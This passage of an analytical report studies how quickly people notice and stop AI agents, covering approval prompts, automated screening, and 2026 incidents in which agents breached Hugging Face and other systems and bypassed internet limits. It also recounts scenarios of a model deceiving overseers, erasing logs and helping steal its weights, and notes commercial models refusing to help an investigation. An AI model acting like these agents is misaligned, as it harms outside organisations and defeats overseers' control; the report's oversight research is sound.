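| The person sets four standing rules in advance | 10.9 | 129 s, including setting the rules | 40% |

The software referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants. The participants spent about 12 seconds on each request, compared with 8 seconds for people who approved everything, but they did not block more actions. Participants who set rules chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

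These results are less discouraging than they look because some of the unrequested actions were helpful, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, and a participant who approved one may have wanted it. Yan also recruited extra people only for the group with standing rules, so its members may have differed from the other participants. Seven of the 18 actions were unrequested, so the experiment can't show whether fewer prompts help people notice a danger that occurs once in a thousand requests.

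### Approving a plan instead of each step

An agent can also group its requests by presenting a whole plan for approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that a plan gives the user more information than the typical prompt, which shows a single line of code. The 39% rejection rate for plans is consistent with this, but nobody appears to have tested how many people find a dangerous step planted in a plan. A plan may also leave out the exact command that later causes damage.

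Grouping actions also changes when people are asked to approve them. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred to confirm at intermediate points rather than once at the end. This preference doesn't show whether people catch more errors that way.

### Letting software screen first

Of these changes, software that checks actions before they run has the strongest evidence. Anthropic tested its own screening program on the same dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers, and it blocked 937 of them (89.0%). The testers caught only six of the 116 it approved, so adding them as a second check would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. If the software and the testers had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116, so the two seem to miss some of the same commands.

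The program did less well on real cases. In an earlier test on 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, the program missed 17%, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 8% to 30%. It also has a tradeoff much like the human reviewer's. Its fast first stage missed only 6.6% of these actions but wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. A slower second stage, which rechecked whatever the first had blocked, cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

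Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with screening. Users chose their own setting, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and an AI model graded the harm. All of this research is Anthropic's own study of its product, which it made the default for most individual and team users in August 2026. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

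*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) raises a different objection, that commercial agents often make users choose between constant prompts and an automated reviewer they have little control over.

### Testing the reviewers

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes limits on each reviewer's workload. When requests exceed the limit, the organisation must slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. It also proposes planting known errors among the real requests and counting how many the reviewers catch.

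The coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues offers some support for planted errors. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a task without defects came between the visible failure and the hidden defect. A reminder that the agent makes mistakes may therefore help, though perhaps not for long, and the sample is small.

An organisation can also use planted errors to estimate the chance that a reviewer stops a bad request under a normal workload, which an approval rate doesn't measure. A reviewer who catches 40 of 50 planted errors has an estimated catch rate of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 66% to 90%. The organisation would have to spread those 50 over a long period, because reviewers who see a planted error every hour will start to expect them and will probably catch more than they would in ordinary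 work.

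## AI agent incidents of 2026: how long people took to notice and stop them

Planted errors can measure how often a reviewer stops a bad request, but not how long an organisation takes to notice agents that act without asking. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their agents had got into other organisations' systems without permission. The published dates give a rough measure of how quickly people responded.

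Responding to these incidents involves more steps than a pilot's or a driver's response. People have to notice the problem, stop it, work out whose agent is responsible and tell the affected organisations. Publication may come much later, so its date is only the latest the developer could have noticed.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its agents could find and exploit software weaknesses. During the test, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to steal the answers. The table combines the detailed timeline in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* with Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It also includes the time of the last recorded action, which Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes from the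 company's later analysis.

| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages with other agents and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security monitor raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July, 19:50 | Responders open a security incident after agents overload an internal server |
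| 7 July | Security tests resume, with a rebuilt server |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first obtain internal data from Hugging Face's systems |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action of the attack |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes a notice, without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
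| 19 July, 12:03 | A security monitor at OpenAI raises another alert |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin to stop the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publishes its first notice |

Accounts differ on when the companies first spoke. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) puts OpenAI's first contact on 16 July, based on a talk the company gave in August. *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* (Satter, Seetharaman and Cai) reports that the two companies first communicated about the hack on or around 20 July. The accounts are compatible if the earlier contact was only a customer's enquiry. OpenAI told the reporters that their article contained several inaccuracies but did not say what they were.

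It is also unclear when Hugging Face noticed the attack. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. That would put detection on about 11 July, the day the attack began. But Hugging Face wrote in its notice of Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests 12 July at the earliest. The company may have taken between a few hours and more than two days to notice the attack.

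### The other incidents

Far fewer dates are public for the other incidents. An OpenAI agent accessed the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. OpenAI knew about it in August, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

According to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026), Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta reported such cases in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack. The attack may have prompted the companies to search their records, or they may have already known about the cases.

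On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around limits on its internet access, and OpenAI stopped the run, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026). By 25 September, OpenAI had said it would also pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (Associated Press, September 2026) instead connects this wider pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. If that is right, OpenAI took much longer than five days to decide on the pause.

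The table gives the intervals for all four cases. For Hugging Face, the first action is when agents first obtained internal data, on 11 July. Figures marked "at most" are based on the date of publication.

| Interval | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Anthropic's tests | Training run of 20 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First action to the developer's first alert | 8.3 days | Unknown | Unknown, at most 4 months | Unknown, at most 5 days |
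| First action to the developer knowing its agents were responsible | 9 days | 44 to 74 days | Unknown, at most 4 months | Unknown, at most 5 days |
| First action to the stop | 2.4 days (by Hugging Face), 8.5 days (by OpenAI) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, at most 5 days |
| Developer knowing to those affected hearing | Same day | 10 to 40 days | Unknown | Unknown |
| First action to the developer's publication | 10 days | Unknown | 3 to 4 months | At most 5 days |

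Only the Hugging Face case has enough dates to show where the time went.

### Nobody watching, and warnings that led nowhere

OpenAI's report records no alert between 8 July, when the agents got back onto the internet, and 19 July. The whole attack took place within those eleven and a half days. The company already had software that scanned its agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it had mostly used this on internal coding agents, not on research tests.

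The alert of 19 July was about agents breaking into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI discovered its role in the Hugging Face attack while investigating that alert. If those agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, the discovery could have taken much longer.

On 27 June, by contrast, the monitor worked and on-call staff investigated the alert. They found agents passing messages through an internal server and using it to reach other machines, but advised that the run could continue. OpenAI does not explain why. Signs of hacking are normal in a test where agents are supposed to hack, so staff may have seen the alert as evidence that the test was working.

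They may also have been reluctant to interrupt expensive work, although nothing published shows that this influenced the advice. In its first public notice, OpenAI (2026) said its new restrictions came "at the cost of research velocity". Security tests had resumed only two days after responders opened the 5 July incident.

What the on-call staff learned in June apparently did not reach the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. OpenAI writes that in early July, these leaders did not know how significant the agents' messages were. Responders repaired the server and reported its flaw to the vendor, and the agents were online again about a day after the tests resumed.

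Hugging Face had a similar problem with its own alerts. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), reports that several monitoring tools picked up signs of the attack, but the alerts were given too low a priority and nobody put the signs together in time. In a passage quoted in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*, the company explains that its responders had to connect thousands of weak signals, most of them from failed attempts.

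### Whose agents they were

OpenAI did not learn that its agents were responsible until a week after the attack ended. Hugging Face knew that AI agents had attacked it, but not which model they used or who ran them. OpenAI had known since 19 July that its agents had broken into its own systems, but did not know they had attacked anyone else.

OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their findings by chance. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of them because of the attack. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server. If they had found that name by 17 July and mentioned it when OpenAI first got in touch, the companies could have made the connection three days sooner.

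Hugging Face's investigation was also delayed when the commercial AI models it first tried refused to analyse the attack, because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran an openly available model on its own computers and finished in hours what would normally take days. It does not say how long the refusals delayed the investigation.

Legal and communication steps took little time in the Hugging Face case, even though outside lawyers were involved in OpenAI's response. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the link and published a notice the next day. In the Medicare case, the government heard at least ten days after OpenAI knew. No public account explains this delay, but lawyers may have wanted to check the facts first, since an admission can have legal consequences. Schneier, for example, asked why US authorities were not charging OpenAI under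 computer crime law.

### Operators' hours and the organisation's weeks

On 5 July, OpenAI's responders had a rebuilt server running 5 hours and 26 minutes after they opened the incident. On 19 July, they began to stop the runs 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. Together, the two responses took 11 hours of the 54 days between the first observation in late May and the stop on 19 July. If the responders had acted instantly both times, the total would have been less than 1% shorter.

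Agents could still do harm in those hours. On 19 July, 2 hours and 40 minutes after the alert, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An administrator account that an agent created that afternoon remained in place for eight hours. In the Hugging Face attack, investigators recovered records of 7,677 actions from 11 July alone, or about five a minute. At that rate, an agent can attempt about 160 more actions if a responder takes half an hour to answer a page, though many of them will fail.

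By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down everything that used the family of models mainly responsible, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more version. Under the NRC's method, which would count a response as finished only when everything has stopped, OpenAI's response to the 19 July alert took ten days.

The advice of 27 June is harder to classify. The staff responded promptly to that alert but made the wrong choice, which would count as a cognitive error (Pc) in the NRC's method for control rooms, not as a late response (Pt). An analyst could record a response time of 22 days, from the alert to the stop on 19 July, but this would not measure how fast anyone reacted.

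The error was probably the organisation's as much as the staff's. OpenAI is now writing rules on which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate and who has the authority to halt a test, which suggests that the on-call staff in June had no clear rules on either.

The time available depends on which warning an analyst counts from. OpenAI's deadline was the moment the agents first took data from Hugging Face, which came about 46 days after the observation in late May, 14 after the June alert and 5 after the July incident. OpenAI missed that deadline by eight and a half days, whichever warning is used.

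### Few cases, and the ones nobody noticed

Only two cases have usable values for how long the developer took to learn what its agents had done: 9 days, and somewhere between 44 and 74. If all such delays come from the same distribution, whatever its shape, the chance that the next one is longer than the longest of n earlier ones is

P(new longest) = 1 / (n + 1)

With two cases, this gives one in three. An analyst therefore cannot treat 74 days as anything like a worst case.

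The record also leaves out undiscovered incidents, and some known ones came to light late. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that in September Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, found that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and begun testing the site on 13 May. OpenAI had mentioned part of this activity in its August report, but other researchers thought his findings went further. The newspaper adds that OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders reported them. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case of its own in September, according to *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (Reuters, September 2026).

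Missing cases make the average delay look shorter than it is, because the incidents that take longest to discover are the most likely to be missing. In an invented example, incidents begin at a steady rate over 120 days, and developers discover each one after a random delay that averages 60 days (an exponential distribution). At the end of the period, the share that they have discovered is

share discovered = 1 − (60 / 120) × (1 − e^(−120/60)) ≈ 0.57

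The average delay among these discovered incidents is about 29 days, less than half the true average, and the other 43% of incidents do not yet appear in any data.

The published cases may also be biased in the other direction, towards slow responses, because a company that stops an agent within minutes may never publish the incident. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. But a company can most easily keep a quick stop private when the agent has not reached anyone else's systems. For agents that have reached other systems, undiscovered cases are probably the bigger gap, so the observed delays are probably shorter than the true ones.

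All of these incidents involved systems under test or in early use, so they are a limited guide to ordinary products. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for ExploitGym to see what the models could do. In preliminary experiments after the attack, the automatic reviewer OpenAI offers customers flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. Detection could therefore be faster in products that use such a reviewer, but customers also run agents in many places that no security team watches.

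The timeline of what people did also rests largely on OpenAI's own account. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, sent three investigators to OpenAI for six days. *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (Fortune, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, while *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives their scope as 26 June to 13 July. Both periods end six days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop the runs.

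### New alarms and rules for halting

Hugging Face says a serious alert now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The company may mention the days because the attack ran mostly over a weekend.

OpenAI is extending the software that reads agents' reasoning to cover training and testing, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

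Under these rules, staff should decide to pause within an hour of the software finding a problem. On 19 July, an hour after the alert would have been 13:03, 100 minutes before the agents read the stored secrets. But the hour does not include the time needed to carry out the pause, and OpenAI was still developing the tools for halting tests across the company when it published its report.

OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible, but the company made it after the event, when it knew what to look for. A page is only the start of a response, as the June alert showed. That alert was genuine, so the new rule would have required a pause, unless staff had classed the alert as false because they could explain it.

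False alarms could weaken the rule over time. If most alerts are about harmless activity, staff will either halt a lot of useful work or get used to dismissing alerts quickly, much as reviewers get used to approving requests. OpenAI has not published its monitors' false alarm rate.

The company is also working on having the system end the test by itself if nobody answers a page within a short time. UN Regulation 157 requires automated cars to handle an unresponsive driver in a similar way. With this change, OpenAI would lose some research time when a page went unanswered, but the agents would not keep running. An automatic stop would not have helped on 27 June, when people answered and chose to continue.

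No published response time yet shows an improvement from these changes. The incident of 20 September comes closest to a test because it happened after OpenAI's August report. OpenAI stopped the run and reported the incident within five days, compared with ten days from the break-in at Hugging Face to its first notice. But these figures include the time taken to publish, and the accounts do not give the hour when anyone noticed the agent or stopped the run.

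METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigation. If the logs recorded when each incident began, when an alert reached a person, and when the agents stopped, analysts could measure whether responses were getting faster.

Companies could also run unannounced drills, in which a harmless test agent breaks a rule at a random hour. A company would need to respond on time in 59 drills in a row to show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of its responses meet a one-hour limit.

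## Putting human delay into forecasts of AI oversight

Drills would show how quickly a company responds to its own agents today. Forecasters need the same information about future systems. Any forecast in which people stop a dangerous AI system, or fail to, depends on how soon they notice, decide and act, but forecasters often don't state the delay they assume.

### Scenarios with a few weeks to decide

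*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025, is a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems overtake its researchers. In August 2027, OpenBrain and the US government agree to have an emergency system for shutting down any data centre where something looks suspicious. A month later, an older model and several monitoring tools find signs that the newest model, Agent-4, is working against the company.

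The safety team asks to suspend Agent-4, but it keeps running because the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. In October, a whistleblower leaks a memo about the evidence, and a committee of company and government representatives has to decide what to do. The story has two endings. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and AI systems eventually kill almost everyone. In the other, it votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain then blocks the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 communicate, questions isolated copies, catches them in contradictory lies and shuts Agent-4 down.

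In both versions, people have time to respond, so the danger is that they choose wrongly (the NRC's Pc) rather than that they run out of time (Pt). The scenario gives no probability for either vote. The committee has time only because AI 2027 assumes that Agent-4 would rather keep the company's trust and shape its successor than escape. AI 2027 also considers it very plausible that nobody would have caught Agent-4 at all.

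AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a version of Agent-4 that tries to escape. Researchers circulate their memo at the end of September. In early October, Agent-4 secretly helps Chinese hackers steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The memo leaks on 10 October, a week of tests follows, and the US President orders the shutdown in late October. The response is correct but takes about four weeks, and a copy of Agent-4 is outside the company for most of that time.

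The authors chose these response times by judgement. A scenario has to follow one sequence of events, so it doesn't show how the ending would change if the response took one week or ten. Four weeks isn't obviously wrong, because in two incidents of 2026 OpenAI took at least 9 days to learn what its agents had done, and the scenario's four weeks begin only after researchers have noticed the problem.

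The later scenario also assumes that AI speeds up the overseers. During the week of tests, Agent-4 and a competitor's model examine each other with methods that would take human researchers months to devise. But Agent-4 has already removed evidence from its logs, and human experts find the results ambiguous.

### Risk models without a separate term for delay

A quantitative risk model gives probabilities where a scenario gives a story. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the research organisation SaferAI models cyberattacks that people carry out with AI's help. It starts from the risk without AI, estimates how AI changes each part of an attack, links the parts in a Bayesian network and draws many random samples. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* explains that SaferAI built nine such scenarios and calculated the risk in each as a product of three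 terms:

expected annual harm = attacks per year × P(success) × harm per successful attack

The defenders' response time is not one of these terms, so it can affect the result only through them. For example, an expert estimating the chance that an attacker spreads from one computer to the rest of a network needs some idea of how soon the defenders will notice. If AI makes the attacker four times faster and the expert thinks only about the attacker's skill, the estimate will be too low.

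Such models rely heavily on expert judgement. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) justifies this by pointing out that loss of control over AI has no precedent, and that the NRC also consults experts. The NRC's experts, however, can draw on decades of simulator exercises. The agent incidents of 2026 provided a few real cases of agents acting without permission, but far too few to replace expert judgement.

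Other researchers have adapted the nuclear industry's methods more directly. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) describes how assessors can trace chains of cause and effect forwards from an AI system's features and backwards from the harm. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that classical probabilistic risk assessment assumes engineers can identify most failures in advance. This assumption matters for human overseers too, because a control room crew usually has a procedure for the accident it faces, whereas an AI company's staff may have to work out what kind of failure they are looking at.

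EleutherAI's *Dynamical Models of AI Governability* treats oversight as a race between AI systems that help people find and fix misbehaviour and AI systems that evade detection. It also includes human labour, which starts out large and becomes less important. Unlike a response time, the model can represent that overseers depend on AI tools and may lose them if they fall behind. But it measures oversight as an amount of work, so it misses cases where a company has enough staff in total but nobody on duty when an alert arrives.

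### Exercises that start after detection

Crisis exercises put real people in the role of overseer. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which participants played a committee of the US National Security Council and had to recommend a government response to an AI crisis. Such an exercise can show what officials would argue about, but it starts after somebody has noticed the crisis and assembled the committee, so it can't show how long those steps would take.

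The participants asked for rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan, all to be ready before a crisis. Their request for rapid analysis suggests that they found diagnosis difficult. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes another simulation, where one participant complained that there was "no plan, no manual" for such events. The institute concluded that current crisis responses may be too slow.

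According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), by contrast, loss of control probably doesn't happen overnight. The two views are compatible, because a company may lose control of a system gradually over months and still have only hours to prevent a particular harm. A forecaster therefore has to say which harm the response must prevent.

### Defining the harm and the deadline

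The first step in a more explicit forecast is to define the harm narrowly enough to give it a deadline. "Loss of control" is too vague, but "an agent copies its weights to a computer outside the company" has a last moment at which stopping the agent would help. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that stopping the source after its effects have spread to other systems may prevent further damage but does not undo the earlier damage. A response after the copy is complete may still be useful, but it counts as late for this harm.

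The time available, which this report calls the time to harm, ends at that last moment. As with driver takeovers, a forecaster must measure both the time to harm and the response time from the same first sign, which may be an unauthorised action in the logs that nobody has noticed yet.

Companies can also give slow responders more time by lengthening the time to harm. In *AI 2027*, the weights file is about 10 terabytes, and OpenBrain closes many of its fast internet connections so that another theft of the same kind would take more than three months. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) also recommends stronger protection for model weights.

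### From four stages to one response time

The next step is to estimate how long people take to detect, diagnose, decide and act, ideally with a separate distribution for each stage. *StepShield* (2026) provides some data on detection by software. This benchmark measures how soon a monitor flags an agent that has departed from its task, and it reports a fourfold difference in early detection that ordinary accuracy scores don't show. An alert within three steps may prevent the harm, but one at step 48 can only help explain it. At about five actions a minute, the rate in the Hugging Face attack, three steps take about half a minute and 48 take about ten minutes.

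How a monitor is set up can add much more delay. According to miclchen's *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, OpenAI's internal monitor reviews each session within 30 minutes of its end. If an agent breaks a rule in the first minute of an eight-hour session and nothing else catches it, people may hear about it eight and a half hours later.

The median total delay can differ from the sum of the stages' medians. If each of the four stages has a median of 6 hours and a log standard deviation of 1, the medians add up to 24 hours. But if the stages vary independently, the median total is about 33 hours, because a long delay in one stage adds more time than a quick stage can save. The median total is 24 hours only if the same incidents are equally slow at every stage. A Monte Carlo simulation accounts for this by drawing a time for each stage and adding the times.

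The rest of the example uses a single lognormal distribution for the whole response. A forecaster would have to do the same if the records contained only each incident's start and end times.

### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. The response has a median of 24 hours and a log standard deviation of 1.2, so about two-thirds of responses take between 7 and 80 hours. The median time to harm is 72 hours, with a log standard deviation of 0.8, and the two times are independent. The formula used for control rooms gives

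P(late) = 1 − Φ(ln(72 / 24) / √(1.2² + 0.8²)) = 1 − Φ(0.762) ≈ 0.22

A typical response takes a third of the typical time to harm, yet more than one in five comes too late.

The model also needs the chance of no response and the chance of a wrong one. If 5% of incidents get no response and 10% of the responses are wrong, then

P(failure) = 1 − (1 − 0.05) × (1 − 0.10) × (1 − P(late))

With these values, oversight fails in 34% of incidents. It would still fail in 14.5% if people responded instantly. The table shows what happens if more capable AI systems cause the same harm sooner and people respond as before.

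| Speed of harm | Median time to harm | Late responses | All failures | Late responses with fixed medians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 72 hours | 22% | 34% | 0% |
| 2 times faster | 36 hours | 39% | 48% | 0% |
| 4 times faster | 18 hours | 58% | 64% | 100% |
| 8 times faster | 9 hours | 75% | 79% | 100% |

A forecaster who used only the medians would conclude that people always respond in time until harm comes three times faster, and never after that. A forecaster who used distributions would find substantial risk before that point, and would find that a quarter of responses are still in time when harm comes eight times faster.

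The chance of a late response depends on the ratio of the median response time to the median time until harm. If harm came eight times faster, people would also have to respond eight times faster, in a median of 3 hours, to keep that chance at 22%. Reducing it to 5% with harm at today's speed would require a median response time of less than 7 hours.

This result can also go into a model such as SaferAI's. Suppose an attacker is skilled enough to succeed in 30% of attempts unless defenders intervene. With the failure rates in the table, the chance of success is 0.30 × 34%, or about 10%. If the attack goes four times faster, the chance rises to 19% and expected harm almost doubles, with no change in the attacker's skill.

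### Misses that repetition doesn't fix

The 5% chance of no response may be hard to reduce by checking more often. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports a test in which Anthropic ran its monitoring software ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The software caught 8 attacks in every run and 12 in only some runs, and it missed the other 20 in all ten.

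Those results imply that the software caught at least 23% of attacks in an average trial. If misses were independent, an attack would have about a 7% chance (0.77¹⁰) of escaping all ten trials. About 3 of the 40 attacks would then have escaped every trial, but 20 did. Multiplying the chances of ten separate misses would therefore greatly overestimate how well the monitoring works. The model should assume that a particular monitor will never catch some incidents.

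### Letting the response depend on the situation

An alert at night may wait until morning, and a familiar problem may need less discussion than a new one. Suppose half of all incidents happen when a company is well staffed and the median response time is 12 hours, and the other half when it is poorly staffed and the median is 48 hours. Then 11% of responses are late in the first case and 39% in the second, or 25% overall.

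The average is higher still if harm also comes sooner in the poorly staffed half. The covariance between response time and time to harm matters here, as it does with collision advisories, so a forecaster should set both times for each situation and then combine the results.

### Varying the inputs

Nobody knows the true inputs, so a forecaster has to try several values. The table changes one input at a time and leaves out missing and wrong responses.

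| Change to the example | Late at today's speed | Late if harm comes 8 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 75% |
| Median response of 12 hours | 11% | 58% |
| Less variation in response times (log standard deviation 0.6) | 14% | 84% |
| More variation in response times (log standard deviation 1.8) | 29% | 69% |
| Slower responses when harm comes sooner (correlation −0.5) | 26% | 71% |

Making response times more consistent helps when the typical response is fast enough, but hurts when it is too slow, because only unusually quick responses succeed then, and consistency makes them rarer. Reducing the median response time helps in both cases.

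Some inputs vary from one incident to the next, while others are unknown but the same for every incident. Suppose that the four speeds in the first table are equally likely, and that whichever is true applies to every incident. Then 51% of responses are in time on average. The chance of responding in time to all of five incidents is about 10%, because if harm is slow, it is slow in all five. Treating the incidents as independent would give 0.51⁵, or about 3.5%. Each Monte Carlo run should therefore draw the unknown speed once and use it for every incident.

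### Why time horizons don't give the speed of harm

METR's time horizon for an AI system is the length of task the system can complete with about a 50% chance of success, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It can't be used for the speeds in the table, because a system with a ten-hour horizon might finish a ten-hour task in a few minutes. A doubled horizon may make new kinds of harm possible, but it doesn't mean that any particular harm comes in half the time.

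Thinking speed is also a poor guide to the time to harm. In *AI 2027*, copies of Agent-4 think about 50 times as fast as people, but they still have to wait for computers to run their experiments. Nor does faster thinking speed up a file transfer. To estimate the time to harm, a forecaster needs to know how long each necessary step takes, including steps that more intelligence can't shorten.

### Automatic halts and Knight Capital

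One objection to this kind of model is that companies can remove the human delay by authorising software in advance to stop an AI system. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) makes this argument for agents that write code. If no code can reach a product before it passes review, the delay that counts is "the pipeline's rather than a person's". Some problems may still emerge after the code is in use, and the company must then trace and withdraw everything the agent has contributed since its last clean check.

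Software can also limit damage that has already begun. *AIR* (2026) describes a system that detects an agent's mistake, contains it and repairs the damage. Containment and repair usually take about as long as the agent's own work. OpenAI has told two members of Congress that it is building automated shutdowns, according to The Next Web (2026).

Financial markets show why such halts are attractive. On 1 August 2012, a faulty system at the US trading firm Knight Capital began sending orders that nobody had asked for. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found in its order against the firm that the system made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks over 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. The SEC said in a press release that the system could not recognise when it had filled an order, and that Knight eventually lost more than $460 million.

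That is an average of about $10 million a minute. If the loss had grown steadily, staff who stopped the system in half the time would still have lost about $230 million. A limit that stopped it after one minute would have kept the loss to about $10 million.

The market access rule already required such limits. Firms must have controls for mistaken orders, duplicate orders, and orders that exceed preset credit and capital limits, according to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. Knight had not connected the account that received the trades to its automatic controls on total exposure, according to Finance Magnates' *A Costly Error*. The automatic protection therefore failed because people had set it up incompletely. Staff then had too little guidance, because the firm also lacked adequate written procedures for responding to a serious technical incident.

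Automatic halts can greatly reduce the risk, but forecasters still need to model the human response. If software stops 80% of the incidents in the example at once and people fail on 34% of the rest, as before, oversight fails in about 7% of all incidents (20% × 34%). But if neither the software nor the staff can detect the remaining incidents, the failure rate is close to 20%. Forecasters therefore need to estimate how often people also fail on the incidents that the software doesn't stop.

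It also matters who may trigger a halt. In the United States, the proposed *AI Kill Switch Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026) would require AI developers to maintain the technical ability to stop running a model and cut off its users. This would shorten the last stage of the response, but somebody would still have to decide to stop the model. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the AI 2027 team's later proposal for a US–China agreement goes further by including kill switches that would let each country disable new computing power in the other if the agreement broke down. The proposal would also give people more time to respond by banning rapid, AI-driven acceleration of AI research.

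### When hesitation is worth its cost

Critics can also object that the model treats every delay as a failure, when people often hesitate for good reason. In *AI 2027*, companies had lie detectors for AI, but ignored them because they raised so many false alarms. Agent-4's overseers also had tools that flagged suspicious thoughts, but the company could not rule out that every flag was false.

An invented example shows when a short investigation saves money. Of 1,000 alerts, 10 are real. A halt costs $100,000, and the harm from a real incident costs $20 million. A 30-minute investigation clears 90% of the false alarms and never dismisses a real one, but the harm may occur during the investigation. The table leaves out the cost of the ten justified halts.

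| Policy | False halts | Cost of false halts | Cost of harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt at once | 990 | $99 million | None | $99 million |
| Investigate first; harm occurs in 5% of real cases | 99 | $10 million | $10 million | $20 million |
| Investigate first; harm occurs in 50% of real cases | 99 | $10 million | $100 million | $110 million |

Investigating first is cheaper if the harm occurs within the half-hour in fewer than about 45% of real cases. If a real incident costs $200 million, that limit falls to about 4.5%. So whether hesitation is sensible or reckless can depend on how quickly the harm occurs and how large it is.

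The calculation overestimates how well investigators perform, because they can also dismiss a real alert, as OpenAI's staff in effect did on 27 June. If they wrongly cleared one real alert in ten, the total in the second row would almost double, to $39 million.

Staff can take a partial measure on weaker evidence than a full shutdown would need, because a mistaken one is less disruptive, and investigate afterwards. In *AI 2027*, when the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain first blocks communication between Agent-4's copies and only later shuts them down. A good forecast would give partial measures their own response times, which should be shorter than those for a full shutdown.

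### Whether data from trained crews apply

Most of the data on human response times come from pilots, reactor operators and drivers. Pilots and operators train for specific emergencies, and their alarms and procedures reflect decades of experience. They also act within seconds or minutes, so the spread of response times measured in a control room may be far too narrow for a response that takes days and involves several organisations. But AI companies can stop many systems with software, while a reactor operator may have to send someone across the plant to close a valve.

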